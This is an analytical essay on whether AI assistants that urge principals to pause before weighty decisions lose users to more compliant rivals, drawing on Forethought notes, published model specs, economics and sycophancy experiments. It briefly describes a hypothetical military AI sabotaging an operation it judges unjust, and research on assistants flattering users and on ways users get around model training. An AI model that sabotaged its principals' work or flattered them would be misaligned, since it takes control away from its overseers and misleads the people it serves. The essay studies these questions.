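# Switching to more compliant AI assistants to avoid being urged to pause

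## What is a pause prompt, and how can a principal get away from one?

AI assistants are programs, mostly built on large language models, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People increasingly use them to make decisions as well as to do chores. Some researchers would like an assistant to do more than answer when a decision is important. It might suggest waiting a week, showing the plan to a colleague, or looking for an option beyond the two being considered. But someone who dislikes this advice can switch to a competitor's assistant or run their own model.

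An assistant's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose instructions it acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for "those whose instructions Claude should give weight to". These are Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. When the question is whether customers will leave, only operators and users count as principals, for example a student, a bank or a ministry.

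A *pause prompt* is a message in which an assistant urges its principal to slow down, consult others or reconsider before an important decision, and then leaves the decision to the principal. If the assistant raises doubts and won't help until the principal has dealt with them, that is not a pause prompt, and principals may well react to it differently.

### Advice, refusals and bans

Suppose the head of a company asks an assistant to draft the announcement of a product that the company's own safety staff want held back. If the assistant suggests that the board see the staff's findings first, and then drafts the announcement, that is a pause prompt. If it declines to write the draft, that is a *refusal*. If the supplier's contract forbids customers to use the model for such announcements, that is a *usage restriction*, which binds the customer even where the model would have written the text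 without objecting. Anthropic, for instance, requires operators to accept its usage policies before they build anything on Claude.

People can easily mistake evidence about refusals for evidence about pause prompts, or the reverse. A principal whose request is refused doesn't get the work, whereas a pause prompt takes a minute to read and perhaps hurts the principal's pride. So people who abandon an assistant that keeps refusing might put up with one that only questions them. A refusal can also stop something on its own if no other assistant will do the job, while a pause prompt stops nothing unless the principal agrees. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about usage restrictions, so it is limited as evidence about advice.

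*AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how a rapid advance in AI might go, distinguishes between proactive behaviour that serves the user, refusals, and "proactive prosocial drives", which are dispositions to benefit people other than the user even if that makes the AI slightly less helpful. A pause prompt can fall into the first or the third category. An executive about to make a mistake they will regret is better off for hearing one, but an executive whose gamble would benefit them and harm everyone else is not, and so has a much better reason to switch to a more compliant assistant.

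An assistant's *AI character* is the set of stable dispositions that its developer trains into it, including how readily it obeys, objects or raises concerns. A *compliant assistant* does what it is asked with little or no challenge. Compliance differs slightly from *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm users' views and plans whether or not they deserve it, because a compliant assistant can carry out a bad plan without praising it.

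### Forethought's draft

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) gives a detailed picture of what a pause prompt might look like. It is an exploratory note, dated 17 April, in which one researcher spent a couple of days on "an initial stab at the problem" and reached "very tentative" conclusions. The researcher imagined people asking an AI for advice, wrote the answers they hoped it would give, and compared these with what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced. The note also includes draft wording for the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave.

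The draft describes the assistant as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". If a decision is unusually consequential, the assistant can point this out and ask whether the stakes allow the user to settle it quickly, alone, and on present information. It can mention options the user has left out. It can also name biases, as things anyone in that position might face and not as an accusation. If it raises a consideration the user did not ask about, such as harm to third parties, it should say openly that it is doing so ("One thing that I'll flag separately") rather than present the point as an answer to the question.

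The draft also limits when the assistant should reframe a question. If the question is clear and the user has given enough context, the assistant should answer it, and it should avoid reframing that would frustrate the user. The suggested test is "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" When the assistant disagrees, it should state its view, give a reason, and then move on and help anyway, because "it's their decision, not yours". Refusals are reserved for requests that break its rules against causing harm.

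These limits work against the purpose of a pause prompt. Forethought wants the assistant to challenge users more when the stakes are higher and their framing seems narrower, but less when they seem more likely to resent it. A hurried, confident leader meets all three conditions. The draft sensibly proposes a test of hindsight for such cases, but users decide whether to keep a subscription well before they have that hindsight. Forethought's stated worry is that an assistant that questions people too often is annoying and can come across as preachy, though one could read the limits as a concession to the problem of users leaving.

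In the example closest to the concerns of AI governance, the principal is the chief executive of a leading AI company. The company's safety team has seen anomalies in its latest model. The team can neither show nor rule out that the model is systematically deceptive, so it recommends pausing capability development until there are better interpretability tools (methods for working out what is happening inside a model). Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and, from what the executive hears, are not pausing. The executive adds that their own company's safety culture is "no doubt" better than the rivals'.

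In Forethought's ideal answer, the assistant first says it cannot tell what the right decision is. It agrees that a warning of possible deception should weigh heavily, but also that a pause by one company could give less careful companies the lead. It then suggests other options. Even if the company carries on, it could publish its findings and its reasons for continuing. The executive could call the other chief executives, since the rumours may be wrong and the rivals may have the same private worries. The company could also take the matter to government, or pause for 90 days with criteria for resuming.

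The assistant then turns to the executive's possible biases. The belief in a superior safety culture may be true, but it is self-serving and hard to check. Years of work towards a capability and a dislike of losing to competitors also make stopping feel harder than it should. Biases like these could lead the executive never to pause, whatever the warning signs, so the assistant asks under what conditions the executive would stop, even if no one else did. Publishing those conditions would help keep the executive to them. The assistant also asks whether the executive should be deciding this alone, and suggests involving the board, external auditors and people who would say so if they thought the decision was a mistake. Near the end it asks how the executive is doing, because an exhausted person might do well to wait.

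The "pause" in "pause prompt" refers to pausing the decision, not development. The assistant doesn't withhold help, and the executive could take every one of these steps and still go ahead with the model.

Forethought rated the assistants' actual answers to this request "fairly bad". They mostly gave long analyses of the strategic situation and recommended what to do, and they rarely questioned the process or mentioned biases. Forethought made similar criticisms of the answers to an imagined OpenAI executive who must divide computing power among several teams. Those answers were too opinionated, focused too much on the attached document, and asked too few questions. The assistants did somewhat better on lower-stakes requests. A couple of them briefly told a legislative aide about the wider value of a pandemic preparedness bill, and the advice to a restless product manager was rated "Ok".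 One person graded all of these answers, on a handful of cases, against ideal answers the same person had written, and gave no count of repeated runs. The results are reasonable evidence that assistants in the spring of 2026 did not reliably produce pause prompts of this kind without being told to. They do not show how often the assistants did so, or how a real chief executive would have taken the ideal answer.

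### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Both companies have written down something close to "speak up, then respect the decision". In Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Askell and colleagues write that if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude "can voice its concerns" but should then fix the bug the user's way. They base this on the user's right to decide about matters "within their own life and purview". That right clearly covers a bug fix, but it less clearly covers the decision in Forethought's example, which is within the chief executive's purview as head of the company but affects a great many people outside it. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to avoid both sycophancy and paternalism, and they leave much to its judgment.

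OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the revision to the growing consequences of what its models do, which require them to use judgment where instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". One of the Spec's five organising values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The passage nearest to a pause prompt concerns a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*: "When appropriate, GPT can surface these considerations and help the user reflect." The model must not then treat its guess about what the user would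 eventually decide as the user's decision, because a model that substitutes its own judgment is "risking paternalism or worse". Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, summarises the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots.

OpenAI had already added a mild form of this to ChatGPT. The Journal's *ChatGPT will not tell people to break up with their partners (anymore)* reports that the company decided a user who asks whether to leave a boyfriend should get questions and pros and cons instead of a verdict. OpenAI also began sending "gentle reminders" to take a break during long sessions. These reminders are not pause prompts, because they can appear when the user isn't making a weighty decision, but they add the same sort of small friction. OpenAI was willing to add it to a service then approaching 700 million weekly users.

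Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Both documents also use permissive wording, saying that Claude "can" voice concerns and GPT "can" surface considerations. This is weaker than Forethought's wish that an assistant should question how a chief executive is going about a decision.

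### The ways out

A principal who does not want pause prompts has several ways to be rid of them, and only some of these involve a rival supplier. In rough order of effort:

1. Ignore the prompt. The whole design allows for this. In Forethought's computing-power example, the executive replies that there is no time for a better process, then dismisses the safety team's worries as "sci-fi nonsense" and asks for a way to present a minimal allocation to that team. The ideal assistant disagrees on one point and then supplies the wording.
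2. Switch it off by instruction or setting. Most rules in OpenAI's Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin, and the new guidance on human agency is among the defaults. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does by default, and wants Claude to follow unexplained instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason, with less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. "Answer the question and do not comment on the decision" would pass easily in a customer-service product. In a defence ministry it might not.
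3. Take the one question to another assistant. This is simplest for a principal who already uses several suppliers at once, a practice economists call *multi-homing*. The awkward question goes elsewhere and everything else stays put.
4. Change supplier altogether. The principal then bears a *switching cost*, which is whatever the change loses in money, time and quality.
5. Run an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and use. The principal can also alter its behaviour by *fine-tuning*, further training on examples of the conduct wanted, and the original developer is no longer in a position to object.
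6. Commission a custom model, from a new supplier or from the present one. Anthropic has "some models built for specialized uses that don't fully fit this constitution", as Askell and colleagues mention in their preface, so a bespoke model need not mean a change of company.

Ways of avoiding pause prompts range from free to as expensive as a serious engineering project. They also differ in whether the principal still sees the advice. A principal who ignores a pause prompt has at least read it, and may remember on the way to the meeting that the rumours about competitors were only rumours. Switching the prompts off, or moving to a model that never produces them, removes that chance.

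How a developer builds the behaviour affects how easily a principal can remove it. One option that Forethought discusses is to put prosocial dispositions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, instead of training them in. If the company publishes the prompt, anyone can read it. But a customer who writes their own system prompt, as operators normally do, can leave the dispositions out.

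### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how people respond when a firm or an organisation disappoints them. They can leave, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns, which Hirschman called *exit*. Or they can stay and try to change things by complaining or bargaining, which he called *voice*. Exit is quick and impersonal, but managers who see sales fall have to work out why. They can learn what is wrong through voice, but complaining or bargaining takes effort, and the managers may not listen.

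A company can easily ignore a complaint from a customer who has nowhere else to go, but the same complaint from one who could leave next month warns of lost revenue. The possibility of exit therefore makes voice effective, even if the customer never leaves. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice when leaving is too easy. The Nigerian railways went on giving poor service despite competition from lorries, and Hirschman's explanation was that the customers who would have complained most had switched to the lorries. Loyalty, the third term of the title, keeps people from leaving long enough for them to complain.

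Hirschman's scheme needs adjusting for AI assistants because he was mostly concerned with firms whose quality had slipped, where both exit and voice push managers to fix it. A pause prompt may be a sign of good quality that the customer experiences as bad. Pressure from exit and voice would then make the product worse, and the supplier would see only that complaints had stopped.

Counting departures will therefore understate the pressure on suppliers to remove pause prompts. A large customer with a second supplier under contract can ask for the prompts to be removed, and may succeed without moving a single user. Individual subscribers have little bargaining power, but a supplier that expects them to leave can tone the assistant down before anyone does. A supplier will hardly notice a user taking a single question elsewhere, because the subscription continues. The visible part of the pressure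 is *displacement*, the movement of users from suppliers bound by a rule to suppliers that escape it. If a law or an industry pledge required pause prompts of only some companies, observers would look for displacement first. Measuring it would miss both the customers who negotiated the prompts away and the users who never sent their usual assistant the awkward question.

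## Why might the option to leave defeat pause prompts?

The argument against pause prompts rests on the fact that the people they are meant to slow down also choose which assistant to use.

1. A pause prompt costs its principal some time and perhaps some pride, and it may leave an awkward record of the warning.
2. Some principals expect these costs to outweigh anything they gain from the advice. They include confident people who believe they have already thought the matter through, and people whose plans benefit them at others' expense.
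3. Another assistant will do the same work nearly as well without the prompts, or the principal can get one that does by instruction or fine-tuning.
4. Those principals therefore leave, or let their supplier know that they might.
5. Suppliers need the revenue, so they either tone the prompts down or lose the customers who dislike them.
6. Either way, the principals whose decisions most need questioning end up with assistants that don't question them.

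Steps 2 and 3 are empirical claims and could be false. Step 6 assumes that the people who dislike pause prompts are the ones who need them, but some people may dislike the prompts because the advice is poor.

### MacAskill and Davidson's counterargument

MacAskill and Davidson (2026) discuss a broader version of this argument in *The importance of AI character*. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Tom Davidson, both at Forethought, believe that AI character will greatly affect how well the future goes. They say the "core counterargument" to this view is that competition and human instruction will erase the effects of any choices developers make about character now.

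Companies compete for profit, satisfied users and public approval, and states compete for military power. This competition may leave developers with a narrow range of workable characters for their AIs, probably close to maximally helpful and perhaps sycophantic, or it may lead them to let customers set the character. Human instructions also limit how much the character affects an AI's behavior. Someone determined to grab power will usually ignore an AI's objections or tell it to behave differently. Users can also use deceptive prompts to get around a model's training, split a task into parts, rewrite the system prompt or fine-tune the model.

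MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI company deciding how to divide computing power between alignment research and making its models more capable. The AI's advice might nudge the decision, but people will make it, probably even in a company that is otherwise fully automated, and MacAskill and Davidson expect market forces and the leaders' priorities to matter far more. Nobody in this example switches assistants, because a leader who can overrule the advice has no need to. Pause prompts can therefore fail because principals leave or because they stay and ignore the prompts, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

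Some experimental evidence supports the claim about competition. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that optimising language models for success in a market can make them misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways people would not want. It also points out that companies have weak incentives to prevent social harms such as disinformation, because the public usually bears the harm. A pause prompt that protects outsiders has the same problem, since it annoys the customer for the benefit of other people. Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, arguing that the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, such as Petri, an automated auditor that tests models for sycophancy, deception and other faults. Such a tool makes sycophancy easier to find, but whether a company then removes it still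 depends partly on what the company thinks its customers want.

### How well do the replies work?

MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures considerably narrow the choice of character, but give four reasons to think a good deal of choice remains.

Market competition constrains AI companies only loosely. Companies with very different cultures succeed, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. In future there may be only a handful of leading companies, or just one, and change may come too fast for the market to eliminate choices that reduce a company's profit only slightly. Users also leave assistants a lot of discretion, because they often don't know exactly what they want. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that an assistant could respond to someone with an ethical dilemma by telling them to look into their heart, declining to advise,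 setting out the arguments, or working through the considerations with them. He thought the market would be close to indifferent between these responses, though they might lead people to quite different views.

This seems right for people who haven't made up their minds, but less convincing for a principal who has already decided and wants the press release. Such a principal can switch off the prompts with one instruction, so it hardly matters how slowly the market works. One company's dominance wouldn't solve the problem either, because its chief executive would then be among the principals who matter most. As MacAskill says, there isn't much commercial pressure on models that a company uses internally. But a chief executive who dislikes their advice can have staff retrain the models instead of finding another supplier.

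Another reply is that what people accept from AI later depends on what they get used to now (path-dependence). Users accustomed to assistants with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that will help with anything, while users accustomed to pure tools may resent any assistant that objects. As evidence, MacAskill says that people accept refusals because AI models have always refused some requests. Similarly, the public might come to either criticise or tolerate companies that let customers fine-tune away ethical constraints.

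However, the habits that form first tend to persist, and the assistants Forethought tried in spring 2026 rarely questioned how a leader was making a decision. Public expectations also do little to constrain any one leader, because a head of government who wants a compliant assistant needs only one supplier willing to defy those expectations.

The reply about smoothing the transition concerns governments and others with hard power, who will eventually make demands about how AI behaves. MacAskill and Davidson would like to settle the terms beforehand, with a broad coalition's agreement and some way to verify compliance. They call this "compromise alignment". In one of their scenarios, a model of exemplary character is used throughout the military, judges an operation unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and a competitor's purely instruction-following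 model replaces the first one. In the alternative scenario, the model follows clear rules about military work, written with input from both political parties, and helps with the operation.

Sabotage is much more provocative than a question, so the scenario is a poor guide to whether a president would drop a model for issuing pause prompts. An agreement in advance could still help, because a government that had accepted the prompts would find it harder to call them disloyal. But the coalition would have to include the people the prompts are meant to slow down, and they could bargain for weak ones. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that influence over government use is "much more limited", but suggested that a single leading company might be able to set its own terms. Governments also cannot always leave quickly. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, the US military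 kept using Claude after a government-wide ban because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

Some readers thought these replies conceded too little. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI character is a big deal*, the essay's forum version, one commenter argued that what AI companies aim for in practice is "almost 100% downstream of competitive considerations". The commenter expected Anthropic either to make large edits to its constitution based on how they would affect competitiveness, or to keep it as something like a marketing document with little role in training. A co-author replied that competition seemed more likely to divert effort from achieving the companies' aims than to change those aims, and asked for an example. The commenter gave corrigibility, the disposition to accept human control and correction. Corrigibility may be desirable for safety, the commenter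 argued, but users could commit crimes with a highly corrigible model that damage the company's reputation or make it liable, so companies make their models "very opinionated on what are OK things to do".

This example weakens the case that competition produces compliance, because a company that worries about lawsuits and its reputation has a commercial reason to sell an assistant that objects. But the assistant will tend to object where the company might be blamed, and many important decisions, such as whether to merge two firms or call an early election, carry little of that risk.

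Michael Dickens made a different objection in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI character is a big deal*. Dickens's main counterargument, ahead of competition, is that superintelligence will control the long-term future and the character of today's models has little to do with aligning it. Davidson answered that the period before superintelligence will shape who controls it and what institutions surround it. Pause prompts are a good example of Davidson's point, because they might influence decisions such as whether a company keeps building a more powerful system despite signs that the current one is deceptive.

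### When is it worth leaving?

MacAskill and Davidson's remaining reply, the most relevant to pause prompts, is that some changes to an assistant may benefit society greatly at almost no cost to the company. This could be true of behaviour in rare situations where market pressure is weak, such as a constitutional crisis, or of behaviour that users don't much mind. They suggest that users might find an assistant that urges them to examine their values "mildly annoying" but not switch to a competitor. They give no data for this, but simple arithmetic shows when it would hold.

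As an illustration, suppose that a principal leaves when

*n* × (*c* − *b*) > *S*/*T* + *L*

Here *n* is the number of pause prompts a year, *c* is the time and irritation each prompt causes the principal, and *b* is the benefit the principal sees in each prompt. *S* is the switching cost, *T* is the number of years over which the principal spreads that cost, and *L* is the yearly loss from using a less suitable model.

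In an example with invented figures, each prompt costs a manager $5 and seems to bring $1 of benefit, a net cost of $4. Changing assistant would cost $600, or $200 a year over three years. The new assistant would be slightly worse at the manager's work, which would cost another $300 a year. Leaving would therefore cost $500 a year.

| Pause prompts | Number a year | Net cost of each | Total a year | Cost of leaving a year | Manager's choice |
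|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 250 | $4 | $1,000 | $500 | Leave |
| Rare | 6 | $4 | $24 | $500 | Stay |
| Rare but resented | 6 | $100 | $600 | $500 | Leave |

At $4 each, the manager breaks even at 125 prompts a year, or about one every three days. An assistant that queries every other email would soon exceed that limit, while one that prompts six times a year would stay far below it. MacAskill and Davidson's remark is therefore plausible for rare, mildly annoying prompts. It is less plausible for prompts that hurt, and a prompt about a weighty decision may hurt more than one about an email. Power can also change the calculation, since a principal with a great deal at stake may strongly dislike being questioned.

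If the principal thinks the prompts' benefits outweigh their drawbacks, the left side is negative and the prompts are a reason to stay. It isn't obvious how often this happens. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites evidence that people trust and prefer sycophantic models. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that making a chatbot more sycophantic, if anything, reduced people's demand for using it again.

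### Taking one question elsewhere

The condition is misleading because it assumes that a principal either keeps an assistant or drops it. A manager who multi-homes can take a single question to a second assistant, with no switching cost to spread over the years and no yearly loss from a worse model. The manager only has to compare the net cost of this one prompt with the cost of asking elsewhere. The prompt's net cost is $4, and pasting in the background might take $2 of the manager's time, so asking elsewhere is worthwhile even if this would have been the only pause prompt of the year.

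A supplier that keeps its pause prompts rare will probably keep the customer, but the customer may still avoid the prompts about the most important decisions. MacAskill and Davidson are right that market pressure is weak in rare situations, in the sense that few subscriptions depend on them, but a user can still avoid a particular prompt.

Some people already use several assistants. In interviews for *LLMartini* (2025), a tool for comparing and combining the output of different models, users rated the need to use several models at once at an average of 5.53 out of 7. They wanted fuller or more suitable answers, and nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid advice. People who compare answers for that reason may even get the same warning twice. But the habit of comparing also makes it easy to go with whichever assistant raised no objection.

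The condition also depends on the benefit the principal perceives at the time. An executive may see no value today in a warning they would be grateful for two years later.

### Weak prompts and strong prompts

MacAskill and Davidson list several ways an AI might resist a request. It could refuse, refuse unless the user confirms the request later, or offer reasons against it but complete the task if the user insists. Only the last is a pause prompt. Users can dismiss it in seconds, which gives them little reason to switch to another assistant but also means they may ignore it.

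People seem to stop paying attention to messages they can click through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. The comparison with pause prompts is loose, because a permission request gives no argument against going ahead, and most of the commands were probably safe, so approving them was often correct. Anthropic then made a mode that replaces this manual review the default. It noted that business customers who use the mode ship about 25% more proposed code changes, so suppliers evidently see fewer interruptions as a selling point.

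A developer could make pause prompts harder to ignore by having the assistant repeat them or press the principal to respond to each concern. But this makes every prompt more burdensome, which gives the principal more reason to leave. If the assistant went further and withheld help for a day, the prompt would become a temporary refusal.

Michael Townsend argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is unclear whether obedient or ethical AI would be better for the long-term future, since obedience increases the risk of misuse and ethical training might make alignment harder. This uncertainty reduces the expected value of work on AI character. Townsend thought some of that work might avoid the choice between obedience and ethics, but suspected that it would also matter less. Pause prompts largely avoid the choice, because the assistant raises its concern and then does as it is told. By Townsend's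 reasoning, they may therefore not matter much.

This dilemma can be partly avoided, because a prompt can work through its content as well as through the trouble it causes. An executive can read "your competitors may be just as worried as you are" as quickly as "sleep on it". In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices moved further from their initial leanings when the chatbot gave them more facts and a greater share of opposing arguments. Longer chats and more questions from the chatbot showed no such link. These are correlations from short experimental tasks, but they suggest that a good reason is more effective than a delay.

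Good reasons to pause help a principal who has missed something, but they have much less effect on one who understands the risk and is happy for other people to bear it. A prompt the assistant can't enforce probably won't make that principal pause, and anything stronger encourages them to switch to a more compliant assistant.

### Leaving before and after a prompt

Suppose an executive reads a pause prompt, cancels the subscription in annoyance and goes ahead with the plan. The executive has still had a chance to reconsider. They might then ask a second assistant that praises the plan, which could weaken the effect of the first one's advice, but they would still know the objection. To avoid a pause prompt altogether, a principal has to leave before it appears or ask a different assistant in the first place.

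Users can switch assistants to avoid a pause prompt only if they expect it, so keeping prompts rare gives some protection. A person who has never had a pause prompt has little reason to avoid one, so an assistant that has handled hundreds of emails without comment can still surprise its user with a prompt about a merger. After one or two such prompts, though, the user will know which questions to take elsewhere. If the assistant first urges pauses over trivial decisions, the user may also lose patience and leave before a serious one comes up.

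Organisations can avoid pause prompts in advance more easily than individuals can. They often test products before buying them, and one administrator can choose a compliant assistant for thousands of colleagues, or switch the prompts off for all of them. Those colleagues may never learn that the prompts existed.

Openness also makes it easier for principals to leave in advance. If a company publishes how its models will advise people, outsiders can check that the advice isn't a cover for the company's own interests, but principals who dislike being questioned can also see which assistant to avoid buying. Keeping the behaviour secret for that reason would be a mistake, because principals who discovered it would have good grounds for distrust.

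### Leaving a bad adviser

Pause prompts can be wrong. An assistant might mistake a routine decision for a serious one, or urge someone to wait when delay is the greatest danger. Its judgment of which decisions are serious might also reflect the politics of the people who trained it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, said many people get "the creeps" at the thought of a model weighing their request against its own agenda of improving them. They might not want to use a model at all if people with a very different philosophy had shaped its values.

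Part of MacAskill's answer was that an assistant that pushed an agenda would not be commercially viable unless people actively chose politically partisan AI. The ability to leave therefore protects users from assistants that preach. It can also discourage flattery. Wiblin stopped using Gemini because its praise was so troubling. Wiblin interviews people about AI risk for a living and isn't a typical customer, but the example shows that people don't always leave for a more agreeable assistant.

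Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a mathematical account of how choice can protect users. In their model a user wants to choose the best action *a*, but this depends on the state of the world *y*, about which the AI models have useful information. The user's utility is *u*(*a*, *y*), and each provider *i* has its own utility *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*), which may be quite different. The main assumption is that some weighted combination of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's:

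|Σ *w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*) + *d* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε* for every *a* and *y*

The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* cannot be negative, *d* is a constant, and *ε* is the largest error allowed. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each of which favours the drugs of the company behind it. No single model's objective matches the doctor's, but if every relevant drug company has a model, the biases cancel out and the average of the models' objectives does match.

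One of their results resembles the case of choosing a supplier. The user evaluates all the models and then uses only the one that serves them best. In equilibrium, where no provider can do better by changing its own model alone, the user does almost as well as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant. By the same logic, if one supplier's pause prompts lean left and another's lean right, users are safer if they can choose between them than if they are tied to either.

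The protection fails if all the suppliers are biased in the same direction. If every supplier gains from flattering its users, no weighted combination of their aims will produce a candid adviser. The model also assumes that users know how each assistant will talk to them and can work out which one serves them best. Someone who hates being challenged may easily get this wrong.

More importantly, the result concerns only the user's own utility. If an executive's gamble would endanger everyone else, competition among suppliers helps the executive find an assistant that serves the gamble well. The people in danger are not the suppliers' customers, so they cannot respond by switching suppliers.

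## Do people abandon assistants that challenge them?

MacAskill and Davidson guessed that users would put up with an assistant that sometimes questioned them. Since 2025, several research groups have given people agreeable and less agreeable assistants and asked which they would rather use. All of the groups recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the results are evidence about the general public and only indirectly about ministers or chief executives.

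### A choice of three assistants

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice and discuss it for three turns with each of three assistants. One assistant agreed with the user and supported their views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. The assistants appeared in random order and were labeled only Models A, B and C. When asked which model they would most want to keep talking to, 273 participants (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one.

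The other 227 people chose either the neutral or the challenging assistant, splitting 125 to 102 (25.0% and 20.4% of the total). Those shares follow from the chi-square statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report for the three-way choice (103.35), although it doesn't show which of the two assistants came second. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. These participants liked agreement, but there is little sign that they minded challenge more than neutrality. A supplier that removed pause prompts and otherwise kept its assistant impartial might therefore win back few of the people who prefer a flattering one.

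The reasons people gave had little to do with the quality of the advice. Those who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the rest to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging assistant to call their choice the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

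In another experiment, which lasted three weeks rather than three turns, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people tired of flattery. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, and asked those with an assistant to hold twelve conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They chose situations in which the user was considering, or had taken, a possibly unwise action, which is when a prompt to pause would be most useful. People with the sycophantic assistant consistently found it more helpful and more understanding than the others found theirs.

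In this experiment, about 16% of the people with an assistant failed to complete all twelve sessions. The rate did not differ significantly between the three kinds of assistant, even though people rated the challenging one lower. Participants earned a $10 bonus for continuing, whereas subscribers pay to continue, so the result is only a rough guide to how real customers behave. Still, the experiment is one of the few in this research to measure whether people left an assistant rather than how much they liked it.

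People who choose the agreeable assistant may also get less advice from other people. In an experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough than those who had talked to a neutral one. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. But prompts to pause often include advice to consult another person, and the sycophantic assistant made that seem less necessary.

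### An assistant that takes the other side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked people how likely they were to use an AI model again after it supported or criticized them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit, where the forum's users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either backed the narrator or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, people who got sycophantic replies rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher than people who got critical ones. They also rated the replies about 9% higher for quality and trusted the model more.

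The 13% is a difference in average ratings on a seven-point scale, not the share of users who would leave. In the live experiment the difference was about 0.6 of a point. This implies an average of roughly 4.7 among people whose assistant had sided against them, which is still on the favourable side of the midpoint.

The critical assistant was also much harsher than a pause prompt. Cheng and colleagues instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whereas a pause prompt makes no such judgment. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, so participants were in effect comparing something like an ordinary product with a harsh critic. The critical assistant scored a little over half a point lower.

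People who discussed their own conflict with the more popular version came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 people. They told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Sycophantic replies swayed both groups' judgment about equally.

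Users may not notice when an assistant is flattering them. Participants rated the sycophantic and critical assistants equally objective, according to Stanford's summary of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. This is possibly because the assistants rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic language. Users' difficulty in noticing flattery weakens the protection that Collina and colleagues expect from competition, because that protection depends on users knowing which assistant serves them best.

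Cheng and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy's appeal varied with people's personality, demographics or attitudes to AI. None of these significantly changed how sycophancy affected their ratings. The liking for agreement seems to be general, so a developer can't assume that only reckless or vain users will be drawn to flattery.

### Does more flattery attract more users?

Conlon and Schwardmann reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of thirty, most of them standard problems in economics, such as dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about two-thirds of the tasks, they then chatted with an AI for around three minutes before deciding.

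The chatbot came in two versions. The baseline imitated the style of ordinary consumer products, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the participant was already inclined to do. The researchers told the other version to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons, which raised the share to 77%. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted to use the same chatbot or a different one in a future conversation. They knew the researchers would act on this choice for 1% of them.

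Overall, people wanted the same chatbot again 65% of the time. The more sycophantic version lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about three points to no change, but hardly with a rise. Participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

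The underlying model made a bigger difference. People were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o. So in the earlier condition for when a principal leaves, *L*, the loss from using a less suitable model, may matter more than modest differences in how agreeable the assistant is. A supplier with the best model could probably introduce some friction without losing many users.

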